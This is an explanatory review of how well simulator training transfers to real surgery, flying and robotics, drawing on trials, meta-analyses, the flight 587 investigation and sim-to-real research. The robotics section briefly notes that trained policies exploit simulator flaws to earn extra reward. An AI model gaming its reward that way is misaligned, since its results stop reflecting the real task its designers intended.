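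Jiang and colleagues divided the rupture studies into randomised trials and retrospective studies, which look back at old records. The randomised evidence is limited. Only ten of the 32 studies were randomised trials, and several of those tested trainees on simulators or pigs' eyes. Only one trial compared simulator practice with no simulator practice and then had trainees perform complete ultrasound cataract operations on patients. It included 12 residents.

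Many of the retrospective studies compare residents who trained after a hospital bought a simulator with residents who trained before. Cataract surgery was becoming safer over the same years, so the later residents would probably have done better even without a simulator. Jiang and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on rupture as high, which seems generous. Their evidence on speed is stronger. Operations were about nine minutes shorter after simulator training, and the difference was statistically significant in both the randomised trials and the retrospective studies.

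Even less is known about harm in other specialties. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* (Li, Li and Yang, 2026) pooled 30 randomised trials and found that simulator training improved surgical skill scores and shortened operations. Only three of the trials reported complications or blood loss.

### What makes simulator practice work

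Proficiency-based training has an advantage over a fixed-length course because people learn at different speeds. In Seymour and colleagues' trial, the slowest resident needed more than twice as many sessions as the fastest. A four-session course would have sent some residents to the operating room before they were ready.

At the meeting where Seymour presented the trial, the surgeon Carlos Pellegrini described a similar pattern in Seattle. Residents' skill there varied widely when they began practising on artificial tissue, but by the end they all performed within 10% of one another. This narrowing of the gap matters for safety if the weakest trainees cause a disproportionate share of the harm.

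Li and colleagues found that results were more consistent across trials of proficiency-based training than across trials in which trainees did a fixed number of repetitions. They estimated that real differences between trials, rather than chance, caused 32% of the variation in results for proficiency-based training and 59% for fixed repetitions. This suggests that training to a set standard makes the benefit more predictable, but it isn't evidence that the benefit is larger.

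A standard can also apply to a single difficult step. In cataract surgery, the surgeon has to tear a neat round opening in the front of the lens capsule before removing the lens. One American teaching hospital had its residents practise this step on a simulator until they reached a target score. According to *The application of novel techniques in ophthalmology education*, residents who had taken the simulator course tore the opening badly in 8 of 58 operations. The comparison was again with earlier residents, who had not taken the course and tore it badly in 24 of 47.

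The amount of practice also matters. Jiang and colleagues cite a French study in which trainees improved markedly after about 14 hours on a simulator, and they note that most studies gave trainees much less time. Such studies may underestimate how much trainees can learn from a simulator.

Trainees also need someone to tell them what they are doing wrong. *Impact of a simulation curriculum training on technical & nontechnical skills* describes a trial in which 33 beginners spent eight hours on a simulator learning colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. One group had an expert's feedback and six hours of lectures, while the other practised alone. The two groups performed about equally well on the simulator, but the first group did better with real patients, in both technique and communication.

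The lectures may have caused some of that difference. Even so, the difference showed up with patients but not in the simulator scores, which is a reason not to judge trainees by those scores.

Trainees may not practise on a simulator without supervision. *Enseignement assisté par simulateur*, a set of French lecture slides, describes trainee eye doctors who learned the basics of a laser simulator and could then use it whenever they liked. They were interested for a few days but soon stopped using it, and they never recorded a session for evaluation. The slides conclude that a supervisor is indispensable, both to teach trainees and to make sure they turn up. If a senior doctor has to be present, a simulator saves less of that doctor's time than its supporters hope.

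Surgeons disagree more about realism. Most eye-surgery simulators can't reproduce the feel of real tissue. Jiang and colleagues consider this a major limitation, and manufacturers are working to add it. Yet Seymour and colleagues got their result with a simulator task that used a sphere in a box. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between virtual reality simulators and box trainers, in which trainees practise with instruments inside a simple box.

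In one Chinese trial that Jiang and colleagues describe, 60 residents practised breaking up a lens ten times, either on a simulator or on pigs' eyes. The residents found the pigs' eyes more realistic, but the simulator group scored higher on that step. (Part of the test was on the simulator, which gave that group an advantage.)

A Danish study in the same review may help to explain this. Eye doctors who had reached a set standard on a simulator for ultrasound cataract surgery also did better on a simulator for the manual operation, which none of them had done before. The benefit was mostly in steps that required similar movements. If that holds generally, a simulator has to reproduce the task's movements, and picture quality matters less. Touching a sphere with a hook would then be good practice for freeing a gallbladder with a hook.

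On this view, simulators should do worse when the surgeon's next movement depends on how living tissue responds. This happens in colonoscopy, because the bowel stretches and forms loops as the camera advances. Researchers have also tried replacing patients entirely with simulators most often in colonoscopy training.

### Replacing patients with a simulator

*Effectiveness of Immersive Virtual Reality on Orthopedic Surgical Skills and Knowledge Acquisition* (Lohre, Bois and colleagues, 2020) states that an hour in the simulator it tested can substitute for 47.4 minutes in the operating room, a transfer effectiveness ratio of 0.79. In the trial, nine senior residents practised part of a shoulder replacement in virtual reality and nine watched a video, then all 18 performed it on a cadaver. The virtual reality group made far fewer critical mistakes, which is good evidence that the simulator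 teaches more than a video does.

But nobody in the trial trained in an operating room, so the trial couldn't measure how much operating-room training the simulator saved. The ratio seems to come from the residents' average operating time on the cadaver, which was 17.1 minutes after virtual reality and 25.3 minutes after the video. Dividing the 8.2-minute difference by the 10.4 minutes spent in the simulator gives 0.79. But a resident who finishes one operation sooner may still need just as much training, and chance could explain the difference in speed.

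To test whether a simulator can replace patients, a study has to train one group on patients and the other only on the simulator. The French slides describe an early example from 1998, in which ten residents learned to treat the retina with a laser. Five practised on patients and five on a simulator with a senior doctor beside them. Jiang and colleagues report that both groups trained once a week for six months. An expert then assessed them and found no difference in the speed or quality of their work. With five people in each group, only a very large difference would have been noticeable. Laser treatment may also be easier to simulate than most surgery, since the doctor aims a beam rather than pushing against tissue.

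Gerson and Van Dam (2003), in *A prospective randomized trial comparing a virtual reality simulator to bedside teaching*, tried the same thing with sigmoidoscopy, a simpler examination that covers only the lower part of the bowel. According to *Validation of a Tool-Based Visual Anorectal Examination Advanced Simulator*, one group of residents had two weeks' access to a simulator with six sample cases, and the other examined ten patients under a specialist's supervision. Gerson and Van Dam then watched every resident examine five patients.

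The residents who had trained on patients did better on most measures. *The Effect of Virtual Endoscopy Simulator Training on Novices* (Qiao, Bai and colleagues, 2014) reports that 70% of the simulator group needed help, compared with 28% of the others, in a trial with 16 participants that appears to be this one. The residents and the investigators knew how each resident had trained, which could have influenced the results.

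Haycock, Koch and colleagues (2010), in *Training and transfer of colonoscopy skills*, ran the largest of the three trials, at four hospitals in Britain, Italy and the Netherlands. They gave 36 beginners 16 hours of training, either on a simulator or with patients. Each beginner then attempted three real colonoscopies in front of an expert who didn't know how they had trained, and the two groups did equally well.

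A fuller account by Koch, one of the trial's authors, shows that both groups performed poorly. A colonoscopy is complete when the camera reaches the far end of the large bowel. The simulator group managed this in 11% of their live cases and the patient-trained group in 7%. The expert stopped one simulator trainee during the first examination out of concern for the patient. The two groups of near-beginners may have looked equal because the test was too hard for all of them.

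On the simulator, by contrast, the first group now completed 95% of cases. Haycock and colleagues thought it unlikely that these trainees had learned to "play the game" with techniques that work only on the machine, because the group would then have done worse than the others on real patients. Their explanation was that real colonoscopy is harder and less predictable. They doubted that simulators would ever completely replace training on patients for complex procedures.

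The trial does suggest, more narrowly, that trainees learned about as much from 16 hours on a simulator, with little teaching, as from 16 hours with patients and an expert's full attention. Those who trained on patients had to perform at least eight colonoscopies in that time. If other hospitals got the same result, they could spare at least the first eight patients of every trainee. An American professional society recommends at least 140 procedures before anyone assesses a trainee's competence, so most of the training would still be done on patients.

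Later evidence gives less support for replacing training on patients with simulator practice. *Virtual Reality Simulation Training in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Khan, Sabrie and colleagues, 2025) pooled trials for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. Trainees who practised on simulators were 1.62 times as likely to complete a procedure without help as those with no training, but only 0.45 times as likely as those with conventional training. Khan and colleagues have low certainty in the second figure, but they conclude that simulators can supplement conventional training and don't recommend them as a replacement.

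This distinction may also explain why earlier reviews were inconclusive. When Qiao and colleagues pooled seven colonoscopy trials, trainees completed 89% of procedures whether or not they had practiced on a simulator. The trials' control groups included people who had trained on patients and people who had only attended lectures or watched videos. Simulator practice can be more effective than lectures but less effective than training on patients, and combining the two comparisons could hide both differences.

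Longer simulator training may help only up to a point. In another study, Koch and colleagues had 18 complete beginners perform 50 or 100 virtual colonoscopies, with occasional tests on patients. The distance the trainees could advance the camera in a real patient rose from 29 to 64 centimetres, but they stopped improving after about 60 virtual cases. The study had no comparison group that trained on patients, and some of the improvement may have come from the live tests. The plateau suggests that trainees need something this simulator doesn't offer to improve further.

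### How long the advantage lasts

Researchers have rarely followed trainees for long enough to see whether those without a simulator catch up. *Multicenter, randomized, controlled trial of virtual-reality simulator training in acquisition of competency* (Cohen, Cohen and colleagues, 2006) came closest, following 45 colonoscopy trainees, some of whom had spent ten hours on a simulator before their first patient. According to Koch, the simulator group's advantage lasted for up to 80 procedures. It had therefore disappeared well before the 140 procedures at which an assessment of competence would begin.

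The surgical trials cover only trainees' early operations, and none shows whether simulator training produces a better surgeon in the long run. *The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance* lists a Swedish trial that followed 13 residents through their first ten gallbladder operations, in which those who had used a simulator did better overall. The SIMULATE trial stopped at 25 operations.

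In OLIMPICS, trainees who had taken the course scored 16.6 points more (out of 40) than the others on a simulated operation three months later, after adjustment for starting scores. By one year the difference had narrowed to 8.5 points. The trained group's score had hardly declined, from 33.7 to 32.9, while the others had improved from 17.9 to 24.2 through ordinary training, during which they ruptured 54 capsules.

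Experienced surgeons seem to have less to gain from simulator practice. Jiang and colleagues describe a Danish study in which researchers assessed 18 cataract surgeons in live surgery before and after they reached a set standard on a simulator. Novices and moderately experienced surgeons improved, but the experts showed no significant change.

Skill learned on a simulator can last with little live practice. *Simulation-based surgical education for glaucoma versus conventional training alone* (Dean, Buchan and colleagues, 2021) describes a one-week simulation course for trainees in five African countries. The course taught trabeculectomy, an operation that lowers the pressure in the eye by making a new outlet for fluid. Trainees scored 30.7 out of 40 on a simulated operation at the end of the course and 28.6 a year later, although half of them had performed no more than two live operations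 in between. The repeated tests may have helped by giving them some extra practice.

It is unknown whether the course made live glaucoma surgery safer. The trained group reported results for 49 operations, six of which had complications. Of the 26 trainees still waiting for the course, 25 hadn't led any operations, and the other had done four.

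## Pilots: how much flying a simulator can replace

Most hospitals use simulators to supplement practice on patients, but airlines use them to replace the real aircraft completely for one kind of training. In *zero flight time training*, a pilot who already holds a licence learns to fly a new type of airliner, and passes the test on it, entirely in a simulator. The pilot's first flight in the real aircraft carries passengers, with a supervising captain in the other seat.

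In *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots*, Bürki-Cohen and Go trace the use of simulators in place of flying to a programme that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began in 1975. Until about 1980, airlines used simulators mainly to teach procedures. Pilots learned to handle each new airliner by flying it, and they had to practise emergencies in the air too, sometimes with fatal results. Bürki-Cohen and Go quote a remark from 2001: "It's a long time since I lost a buddy in a training accident."

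An airline can leave out the practice flights because its pilots have already spent thousands of hours flying other aircraft, so this doesn't show that beginners can become competent without live practice. The 49 newly hired pilots in Bürki-Cohen and Go's experiment had flown between just under 3,000 and almost 17,000 hours. A surgical equivalent would be a consultant learning to use a new machine. The first flights with passengers are also supervised practice, since the captain can take over.

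Zero flight time training therefore shows that an experienced pilot can adapt existing skill to a new aircraft in a simulator, but not whether someone who has never flown could learn to fly in one. The evidence on that comes from flying schools.

### Beginners in light aircraft

In *Transfer of Training from Flight Training Devices to Flight for Ab-Initio Pilots*, Macchiarella, Arban and Doherty (2006) studied 38 students at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida, who had flown for an average of about 15 minutes before the course. Eighteen of them trained for a private pilot's licence entirely in a Cessna 172. The other 20 did 60% of their training in a simulator built around a real Cessna cockpit, with a wide screen and no moving platform. This second group had to perform each task to the official standard in the simulator before trying it in the air.

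The instructors counted how many attempts each student needed in the aircraft to reach the standard on 34 tasks. The researchers then calculated a transfer effectiveness ratio for each task, using attempts instead of hours. Some of the results were as follows:

| Task | Attempts in the air, aircraft-only group | Attempts in the air, simulator group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal landing | 20.8 | 5.1 | 2.10 |
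| Flying the circuit around an airport | 11.7 | 4.0 | 2.19 |
| Recovering from a stall with the engine idling | 5.4 | 2.8 | 0.27 |
| Landing on a short runway | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.27 |
| Level flight by instruments alone | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| Diverting to another airport | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.02 |

The ratio was positive for 33 of the 34 tasks, and the simulator group needed significantly fewer attempts for 18 of them. Landing benefited most, which is encouraging because a beginner's bad landing can damage the aircraft or injure someone. Its ratio of 2.1 implies that seven or eight simulated landings saved almost 16 real ones. That may exaggerate the effect, because every real flight ends with a landing, and students who trained only in the air may have recorded many landings simply because they flew more often.

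Macchiarella and colleagues offer several explanations for the low ratios. The simulator's scenery was detailed around the home airport but poor at low altitude elsewhere, which made it less useful for learning to navigate by landmarks. The simulator also didn't reproduce all the air currents that disturb a real aircraft in level flight. Some tasks probably left little room for improvement as well. For example, students without a simulator learned to divert in one or two attempts, so simulator training could save them one attempt at most.

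The study has weaknesses. The instructors who recorded each attempt had also taught the students, so they knew who had used the simulator. The researchers had to fill in almost 10% of the data with group averages.

Students who completed the Embry-Riddle simulator course flew about 28 hours in the aircraft. Povenmire and Roscoe's students in Illinois needed 37.9 hours on average after 11 hours in a much simpler trainer, although the courses were more than thirty years apart and differed in many other ways. The Embry-Riddle course fixed its mix of simulator and aircraft time in advance, so the study doesn't show how far flying hours could be reduced, and it doesn't support eliminating them.

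Other studies of beginners also found useful but incomplete transfer. Macchiarella and colleagues cite research on US Army helicopter trainees in which practice in a fairly basic simulator had an average ratio of 0.55 across eight manoeuvres.

*Quantifying the Transfer Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Simulator Pre-Training Program* (Guthridge, 2025) covers 37 student pilots who took simulator lessons guided by AI software before their flying course began. The lessons reduced the flying hours, ground teaching and calendar days that students needed to complete the training before their first solo flight, which comes early in a pilot's training.

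Much of the recent research tests pilots in a second simulator instead of an aircraft. Neal, Fussell and Hampton (2020), in *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature*, found 26 experiments on simulator training for aeroplane pilots published since 2004. Only ten tested the pilots in an aircraft. The other 16 used a second simulator, which is cheaper and safer and gives every pilot the same conditions. But if both simulators leave out the same feature of real flight, the experiment can't show whether that feature matters.

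In *Virtual Reality Flight Simulation*, Somerville, Lynar and colleagues (2026) tested 60 university students before training with a virtual reality headset and another 46 after it. The second group flew much more accurately, with an effect size of 0.946, meaning that the difference between the group averages was nearly as large as the typical spread between students. However, the test used the same software, controls and flight pattern as the training, though on an ordinary computer screen. The students had certainly learned that pattern on that program, but how much this would help them in a Cessna is unknown. The earlier headset studies that Somerville and colleagues cite found effects ranging from a large benefit to a large negative effect.

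### Why each further hour saves less

A cheap trainer can be useful for some lessons and nearly useless for others. *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of Personal Computer-Based Aviation Training Devices* (Taylor, Lintern and colleagues, 1997) tested a trainer made from a desktop computer, a 20-inch screen and a set of flight controls. The FAA paid for the study because it was considering letting students count time on such machines towards a qualification. The participants were students at the University of Illinois who could already fly a light aircraft in clear weather and were learning to fly by instruments alone.

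One group learned each task on the computer and then in the aircraft, while the other trained only in the aircraft. Computer training saved the most attempts in the air when a task was new. In the lesson that introduced the instrument landing system, which uses radio beams to guide the pilot down to the runway, the computer group needed 1.50 attempts in the air, a third fewer than the other group's 2.25. When students reviewed the same approach in the next lesson, the groups needed 1.20 and 1.36 attempts, a difference that chance could explain.

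Taylor and colleagues report savings of 15% to more than 40% on some exercises and about zero on others. In a few cases the computer group did worse, by up to 25%, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Over the two courses, the computer group needed 47.4 flying hours and the other group 51.3. Students in the computer group spent more than 26 hours on the computer to save about four hours of flying, a transfer effectiveness ratio of about 0.15. The computer still saved money, at $5 an hour compared with $69 for the aircraft, before counting the instructor's time.

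Taylor and colleagues calculated that students could have saved the same four hours with about 11 hours on the computer, a ratio of about 0.35, if they had used it only for lessons that introduced new skills. The overall saving was also low partly because the FAA required 16.5 hours of cross-country flying that the computer couldn't replace.

Each additional hour in the simulator saves less flying time because the student has less left to learn from it. Suppose a course takes 45 flying hours without a simulator, and the simulator can teach the skills that account for 10 of those hours. Suppose also that each hour in the simulator teaches 30% of what the student can still learn from it. The first hour then saves 3 hours of flying (30% of 10), the second saves 2.1 hours (30% of the remaining 7), and the tenth saves about 0.12 hours, or seven minutes.

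After ten hours in this simulator, the student has saved 9.7 hours of flying. Another hundred hours would save at most 0.3 more, and the student would still need 35 hours in the air. Only a simulator that taught some of the missing skills could reduce that number. Real students progress less evenly than this, but Povenmire and Roscoe found that the savings from each additional simulator hour fell in a similar way. Neal and colleagues describe a 1998 review of military research in which some studies found that performance stopped improving after about 25 missions.

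The limit matters when regulators decide how much real flying a new airline pilot needs. In 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, introduced a *multi-crew pilot licence* for airline copilots. It requires at least 240 hours of training, most of which can take place in simulators. Trainees still learn the basics in a light aircraft, and they normally practise take-offs and landings in the airliner before carrying passengers. The United States has instead generally required airline copilots to have about 1,500 hours of flying since 2013.

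Simply comparing these two groups of copilots wouldn't show how much the flying hours matter, because airlines often select multi-crew trainees themselves and prepare them for a particular job. If those trainees performed better, the selection or the specialised course could be the reason. Any initial disadvantage might also disappear after a few months of airline flying. A fair test would compare similar recruits who differed mainly in how many hours they had flown.

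### Moving platforms

Large airline simulators usually stand on six moving legs that tilt and shake the cockpit as the pilot flies. Many people would expect this motion to improve training, since pilots also feel a real aircraft move.

Bürki-Cohen and Go tested the idea on 49 newly hired pilots who had never flown the Boeing 717. The pilots practised landing with one engine in shifting winds and handling an engine failure during take-off, in a 717 simulator with its motion either on or off. The researchers then turned the motion on for everyone and tested them without announcing the engine failures.

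During practice, the pilots whose simulator moved pressed the rudder pedal about half a second sooner after an engine failed, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. When both groups then flew with motion, they reacted equally fast. Movement seems to have alerted pilots to the failure even if they hadn't practised with it.

Each group had small lasting advantages. Pilots who had trained with motion kept the control column steadier after an engine failure and held their speed about one knot closer to the target. Those who had trained without it used the pedals more steadily during the landing. The experiment had complete simulator recordings for only 29 pilots and could have missed a difference in reaction time of less than about 0.4 seconds. It also used the moving simulator in place of a real aircraft, so it can't show how either group would have flown a 717.

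The largest analysis of experiments on simulator motion, a 2012 meta-analysis, combined 24 results from studies published between 1963 and 2011. According to AVweb's *Simulator Training*, it found "no evidence that simulator motion improves flight performance in real aircraft". It did find signs that motion helps complete beginners learn to respond to outside disturbances, such as gusts, and helps people learn to control less stable vehicles, such as helicopters. Motion seemed unimportant for experienced pilots practising ordinary manoeuvres in aeroplanes.

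The two findings are compatible if the benefits appeared mainly when researchers tested people in a moving simulator, since such a test favours anyone who has practised in one. Training with motion may still help beginners fly a real aircraft, but the meta-analysis doesn't show that it does.

One reason for the weak results is that a platform can't move like an aircraft. The legs in Bürki-Cohen and Go's simulator had about 1.2 metres of usable travel, so the cockpit could give the pilot a short push but couldn't keep accelerating. It then had to return to the middle, a movement the real aircraft wouldn't make. Training with poorly timed motion can be worse than training without motion.

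People also tolerate errors in a simulator's motion. AVweb describes a 1976 experiment in which researchers randomly reversed the direction of the simulator's tilt during turns. None of the participants noticed anything unusual, even when asked.

*Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator* (2018) describes an earlier trial in which six pilots qualified to fly a twin-engine turboprop after training only in a simulator without a moving platform. Six pilots are too few to show that simulators with and without a moving platform are equally good, but the result shows that the platform isn't essential.

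A simulator can therefore look and feel less realistic without teaching less, as long as the missing features don't change what the pilot should do. Students at Embry-Riddle practised stalls in a simulator that gave no sensation of falling, so they had to watch the instruments and the view outside. The same habits worked in the aircraft, and these students needed about half as many attempts as the others.

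Pilots' opinions of a simulator are a poor guide to how well it trains them. In Bürki-Cohen and Go's experiment, pilots who trained with motion found the simulator more acceptable than those who trained without it, but they showed no clear advantage in flying. A convincing simulator can also teach a dangerous response.

### The crash of flight 587

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587 took off from New York behind another large jet and flew into its wake, the swirling air an aircraft leaves behind it. The first officer, who was flying the Airbus A300-600, responded by pressing the rudder pedals too hard, first to one side and then to the other. The rudder, a hinged panel on the tail fin, swings the nose left or right. Its movements put about twice the load on the fin that the designers had expected in service, and the fin broke off. The crash killed all 260 people on board and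 five on the ground, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

The first officer had practised for such an encounter in a simulator. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) describes an exercise from American's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, which taught pilots to recover from extreme roll or pitch angles. The instructor told the pilots that they were following a heavy jet, warned them about its wake, and then pressed a button. The simulated aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way, then past 90 degrees the other way, taking its wings beyond vertical.

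The simulator disabled the rudder and the other controls for rolling the aircraft until it had tilted by 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed, then restored them over about a second. A pilot who made a prompt, moderate correction would have seen it fail while the aircraft kept rolling towards the vertical. The controls started to work only once the situation called for a strong response.

Real wakes rarely do this to an aircraft as large as an A300. The NTSB found only a few reports of large airliners meeting a wake between 1988 and 1999. In those reports, pilots usually estimated a tilt of 30 degrees or less, and never more than 60. A real A300 would also have responded to the controls immediately. Its rudder pedals were unusually sensitive at high speed, needing only a light push and a small movement.

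The investigators concluded that the exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what wakes do and taught him to respond too aggressively. They also concluded that he could have developed ways of using the controls that would have surprising effects in a real aircraft (FAA, *AA587 findings*, 2022). This is the negative transfer that Payne warned about.

The training was only part of the explanation. The board found that the probable cause was the fin failing under loads created by the first officer's unnecessary and excessive use of the rudder. It listed the training programme and the design of the A300's rudder system as contributing factors, and also found that he tended to overreact to wakes. The classroom part of the programme had encouraged pilots to use the rudder to recover from a roll, and pilots in general knew too little about how the rudder behaved at high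 speed. Nobody can tell how he would have reacted without the simulator exercise.

Several people had seen problems with the programme years before the crash. In May 1997, one of American's managers wrote of "grave concerns" about the flying techniques it taught. A month later, the chief test pilot at Airbus wrote to colleagues that simulators were particularly inaccurate when an aircraft flew partly sideways, as it does after a large rudder movement. Pilots who practised using the rudder in a simulator might therefore draw the wrong conclusion. In August, representatives of Boeing, Airbus and the FAA told American that the programme was excellent overall but placed too much emphasis on the rudder.

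American replied that it didn't teach pilots to use the rudder first or on its own. Its training video told them to apply small amounts of rudder smoothly and warned that too much could make them lose control. The airline also said its exercises stayed within the range for which the simulator had valid data. Even if they did, a pilot could still learn the wrong lesson, because the exercise deliberately disabled the controls in a simulator that otherwise calculated the aircraft's motion correctly.

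After the crash, American stopped presenting the exercise as a wake encounter. Instructors now put the simulated aircraft into an unusual position, freeze it while they discuss the situation, and then let the pilot recover. The board suggested that airlines might teach this kind of awareness better with simpler equipment, such as a simulator without motion or an ordinary computer screen, which would be less likely to give pilots false information.

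### Learning to recover from a stall

American's programme also left out one important emergency, the full stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, even close to the ground. American's pilots only practised flying near a stall because, as an airline manager told the NTSB, simulators couldn't reproduce a full one.

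Simulator engineers work from measurements of how an aircraft responds to its controls, and most of these come from normal flight. In a stall, the airflow separates from the wing, and the aircraft may shake, roll unexpectedly or respond weakly to the controls. If the simulated aircraft stays steady instead, a pilot may learn a recovery that works only in the simulator. Airlines can't solve this by practicing stalls in real airliners, which would be dangerous and expensive.

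The problem became harder to ignore in 2009, when a Colgan Air crew stalled a turboprop near Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. In 2013 the FAA required US airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls and other upsets, but gave them until March 2019 to begin. Aerospace America reports that the delay was partly because it was difficult to simulate how a particular aircraft behaves in a stall.

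In answers to airlines reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA acknowledged that many simulators lacked the data for full stalls and some other upset exercises. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016) then set technical requirements for simulating full stalls, recovery from upsets, icing, gusty crosswinds and bounced landings. Under guidance that the FAA (2014) issued and later revised, any simulator used for full-stall training after 12 March 2019 needs a separate evaluation and approval for that purpose.

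Europe put more emphasis on avoiding stalls. Since May 2016, European airline pilots have had to receive training that deals mainly with detecting and preventing them, according to Aerospace America. This training requires less of a simulator, because pilots can practise recognising the warning signs before the aircraft reaches the conditions that are hardest to model.

Making the simulator accurate still takes some real flying. Embry-Riddle's engineers built the stall model for their Cessna simulator from measurements made in the aircraft, including during stalls. A few planned test flights allowed many students to practise on the ground first. Such measurements are harder to make in a large airliner, and some combinations of speed and angle may be too dangerous even for test pilots.

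The Embry-Riddle results show that stall practice can carry over to a real aircraft when the simulator models stalls well. But those students expected to stall and had an instructor beside them. An airline crew's first real stall is likely to be unexpected, and the new simulator standards alone can't ensure that the pilots will respond correctly.

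## Robots: policies trained in simulation and tested on real machines

Engineers often train a robot's policy entirely in simulation, so it has no real-world experience to help it detect the simulator's mistakes. An airline pilot who practises stalls in an inaccurate simulator has already flown real aircraft and may notice that something is wrong. The policy also gets far more practice than any pilot. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, NVIDIA generated 780,000 simulated attempts for one humanoid robot model in 11 hours, as many as a person could demonstrate in about 6,500 hours.

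With that much practice, a policy is likely to learn to exploit any flaw in the simulator that earns extra reward. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) gives the example of policies that take shortcuts through space a real robot couldn't cross.

### How small errors grow

One way to compare a simulator with reality is by how much reward the same policy would earn in each. The expected total is the policy's *value*. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor called the *discount*. With a discount of 0.99, a reward counts for 99% as much as it would have one step earlier. If a policy can earn between 0 and 1 per step, its value can't exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100.

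Suppose the delivery cart on the loading dock now earns 1 point for every move that keeps it on the dock, and nothing after a fall. On the real dock, its wheels slip and it falls off the edge on one move in 2,000. The simulator leaves out these slips, so its probability of staying on the dock is 0.0005 too high and its probability of falling is 0.0005 too low. The *transition error* is the sum of these absolute differences, 0.001 per move.

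In 2002 Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the *simulation lemma*, which limits how far apart the two values can be. If the simulator's rewards are correct, the limit is:

difference in value ≤ (discount × transition error) ÷ (2 × (1 − discount)²)

For the cart, this is 0.99 × 0.001 ÷ 0.0002, or 4.95. An error of 0.001 per step can therefore lower the score by about 5 points out of a possible 100, and an error of 0.01 can lower it by about 50.

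The loss is so large because the formula divides by 1 − discount twice. A longer task gives the robot more chances to encounter the simulator's error, and each time it may lose all the reward that would have followed. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors in the reward itself cause a smaller loss. If every simulated reward is off by 0.001, the total changes by at most 0.1.

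Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the standard formula exaggerates the damage from larger errors because, in effect, it counts new falls by a cart that has already fallen. Their exact limits on the loss are 4.7 points for an error of 0.001 and 33 for an error of 0.01. The cart loses exactly this much. Its value is 100 in the simulator, but its real value is 95.3 if it slips on one move in 2,000 and 66.9 if it slips on one in 200.

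These figures are for a single policy. When training picks the policy that scores best in the simulator, that policy can fall short of the one that works best on the real machine by up to twice the limit, because the simulator's score may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the better one.

All of this describes the worst case. In practice some errors cancel out, and a robot that can see it has drifted off course can steer back. But the cart reaches the worst case because its simulator leaves out one rare event with permanent consequences, the kind of event designers can easily overlook.

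### Measuring the real machine

The most direct remedy is to measure the robot and adjust the simulator until the two behave alike. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, describes doing this for a pair of robot arms. Engineers recorded the real arms while a person operated them, then replayed the same commands in the simulator. A search program adjusted how hard the simulated joints pull towards their targets and how strongly they resist fast movement. The engineers kept some recordings out of the search as a test, and they report that the simulated arms ended up within millimetres of the real ones.

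The robot has to do something informative while engineers measure it. They learn little about friction from an object that never slips, or about how quickly the motors respond from a slow movement through empty air. *Physical AI* recommends fast reversals, controlled pushes and loaded lifts, all within safe limits. These tests deliberately produce the kinds of events that the robot would otherwise be unprepared for later. Embry-Riddle's engineers similarly stalled a real Cessna in test flights to build their simulator.

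Measurement can correct wrong numbers in a simulator, but it can't add what the simulator leaves out. If the designers didn't include the soft pads on a gripper or the twisting of its cables, no setting for friction or weight will make up for the omission.

### Training across many simulators

Engineers never know every number exactly, so they also train the policy in many simulators that differ at random. This is *domain randomisation*. Instead of finding the best policy for one simulated world, the program looks for the policy with the best average:

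maximise over θ: E<sub>ξ∼p</sub> [ J(π<sub>θ</sub>; ξ) ]

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside it. ξ is one set of simulator conditions, such as friction, weights and delays, and p gives the probability of each set in the range the engineers have chosen. J is the total reward the policy can expect under one set of conditions, and E is the average over all the sets, weighted by their probabilities.

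Suppose nobody knows whether the real dock will be wet. A fast policy scores 100 on a dry dock and 20 on a wet one, while a slow policy scores 80 on both. Training on dry docks alone selects the fast policy. If half the simulated docks are wet, the fast policy averages 60, so training selects the slow one.

If the real dock is always dry, the engineers have given up 20 points for nothing, and *Physical AI* warns that very wide ranges produce overcautious policies. Giving wet docks a low probability causes the opposite problem. If one simulated dock in 20 is wet, the fast policy wins with an average of 96, although it will do badly whenever it rains, because a high average can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Engineers can partly avoid this trade-off by training a policy that adapts, for example one that slows the cart when its wheels start to spin.

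In 2019 OpenAI used an automatic form of domain randomisation to train a robot hand to handle a Rubik's cube. Whenever the policy did well enough, the software widened the range of simulated conditions. The training used months of large-scale computing, with no attempts on the real hand. The real hand then solved the cube in six of ten trials when the cube needed 15 turns, and in two of ten when it needed 26, the most any cube can need.

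A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and sensors inside the cube helped track it. Even so, the policy learned the delicate skill of turning them without dropping a real cube during training. It then failed in eight of the ten hardest trials, a rate that would be unacceptable in a task where failure could cause harm.

### Correcting the simulator with a little real data

Swift, a racing drone, trained in a simulator and with some real flying. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) report that Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and recorded the fastest time. The drones flew through seven gates on a 75-metre lap, and Swift used only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer.

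Kaufmann and colleagues first trained a policy in simulation, then used it to fly a drone around the real track while external cameras measured the drone's exact position. They used the recordings to measure how the drone's motion differed from the simulator's predictions and how far off its own position estimates were. They built a model of each kind of error, added both to the simulator and continued training there. They describe the real data they needed as "a small amount".

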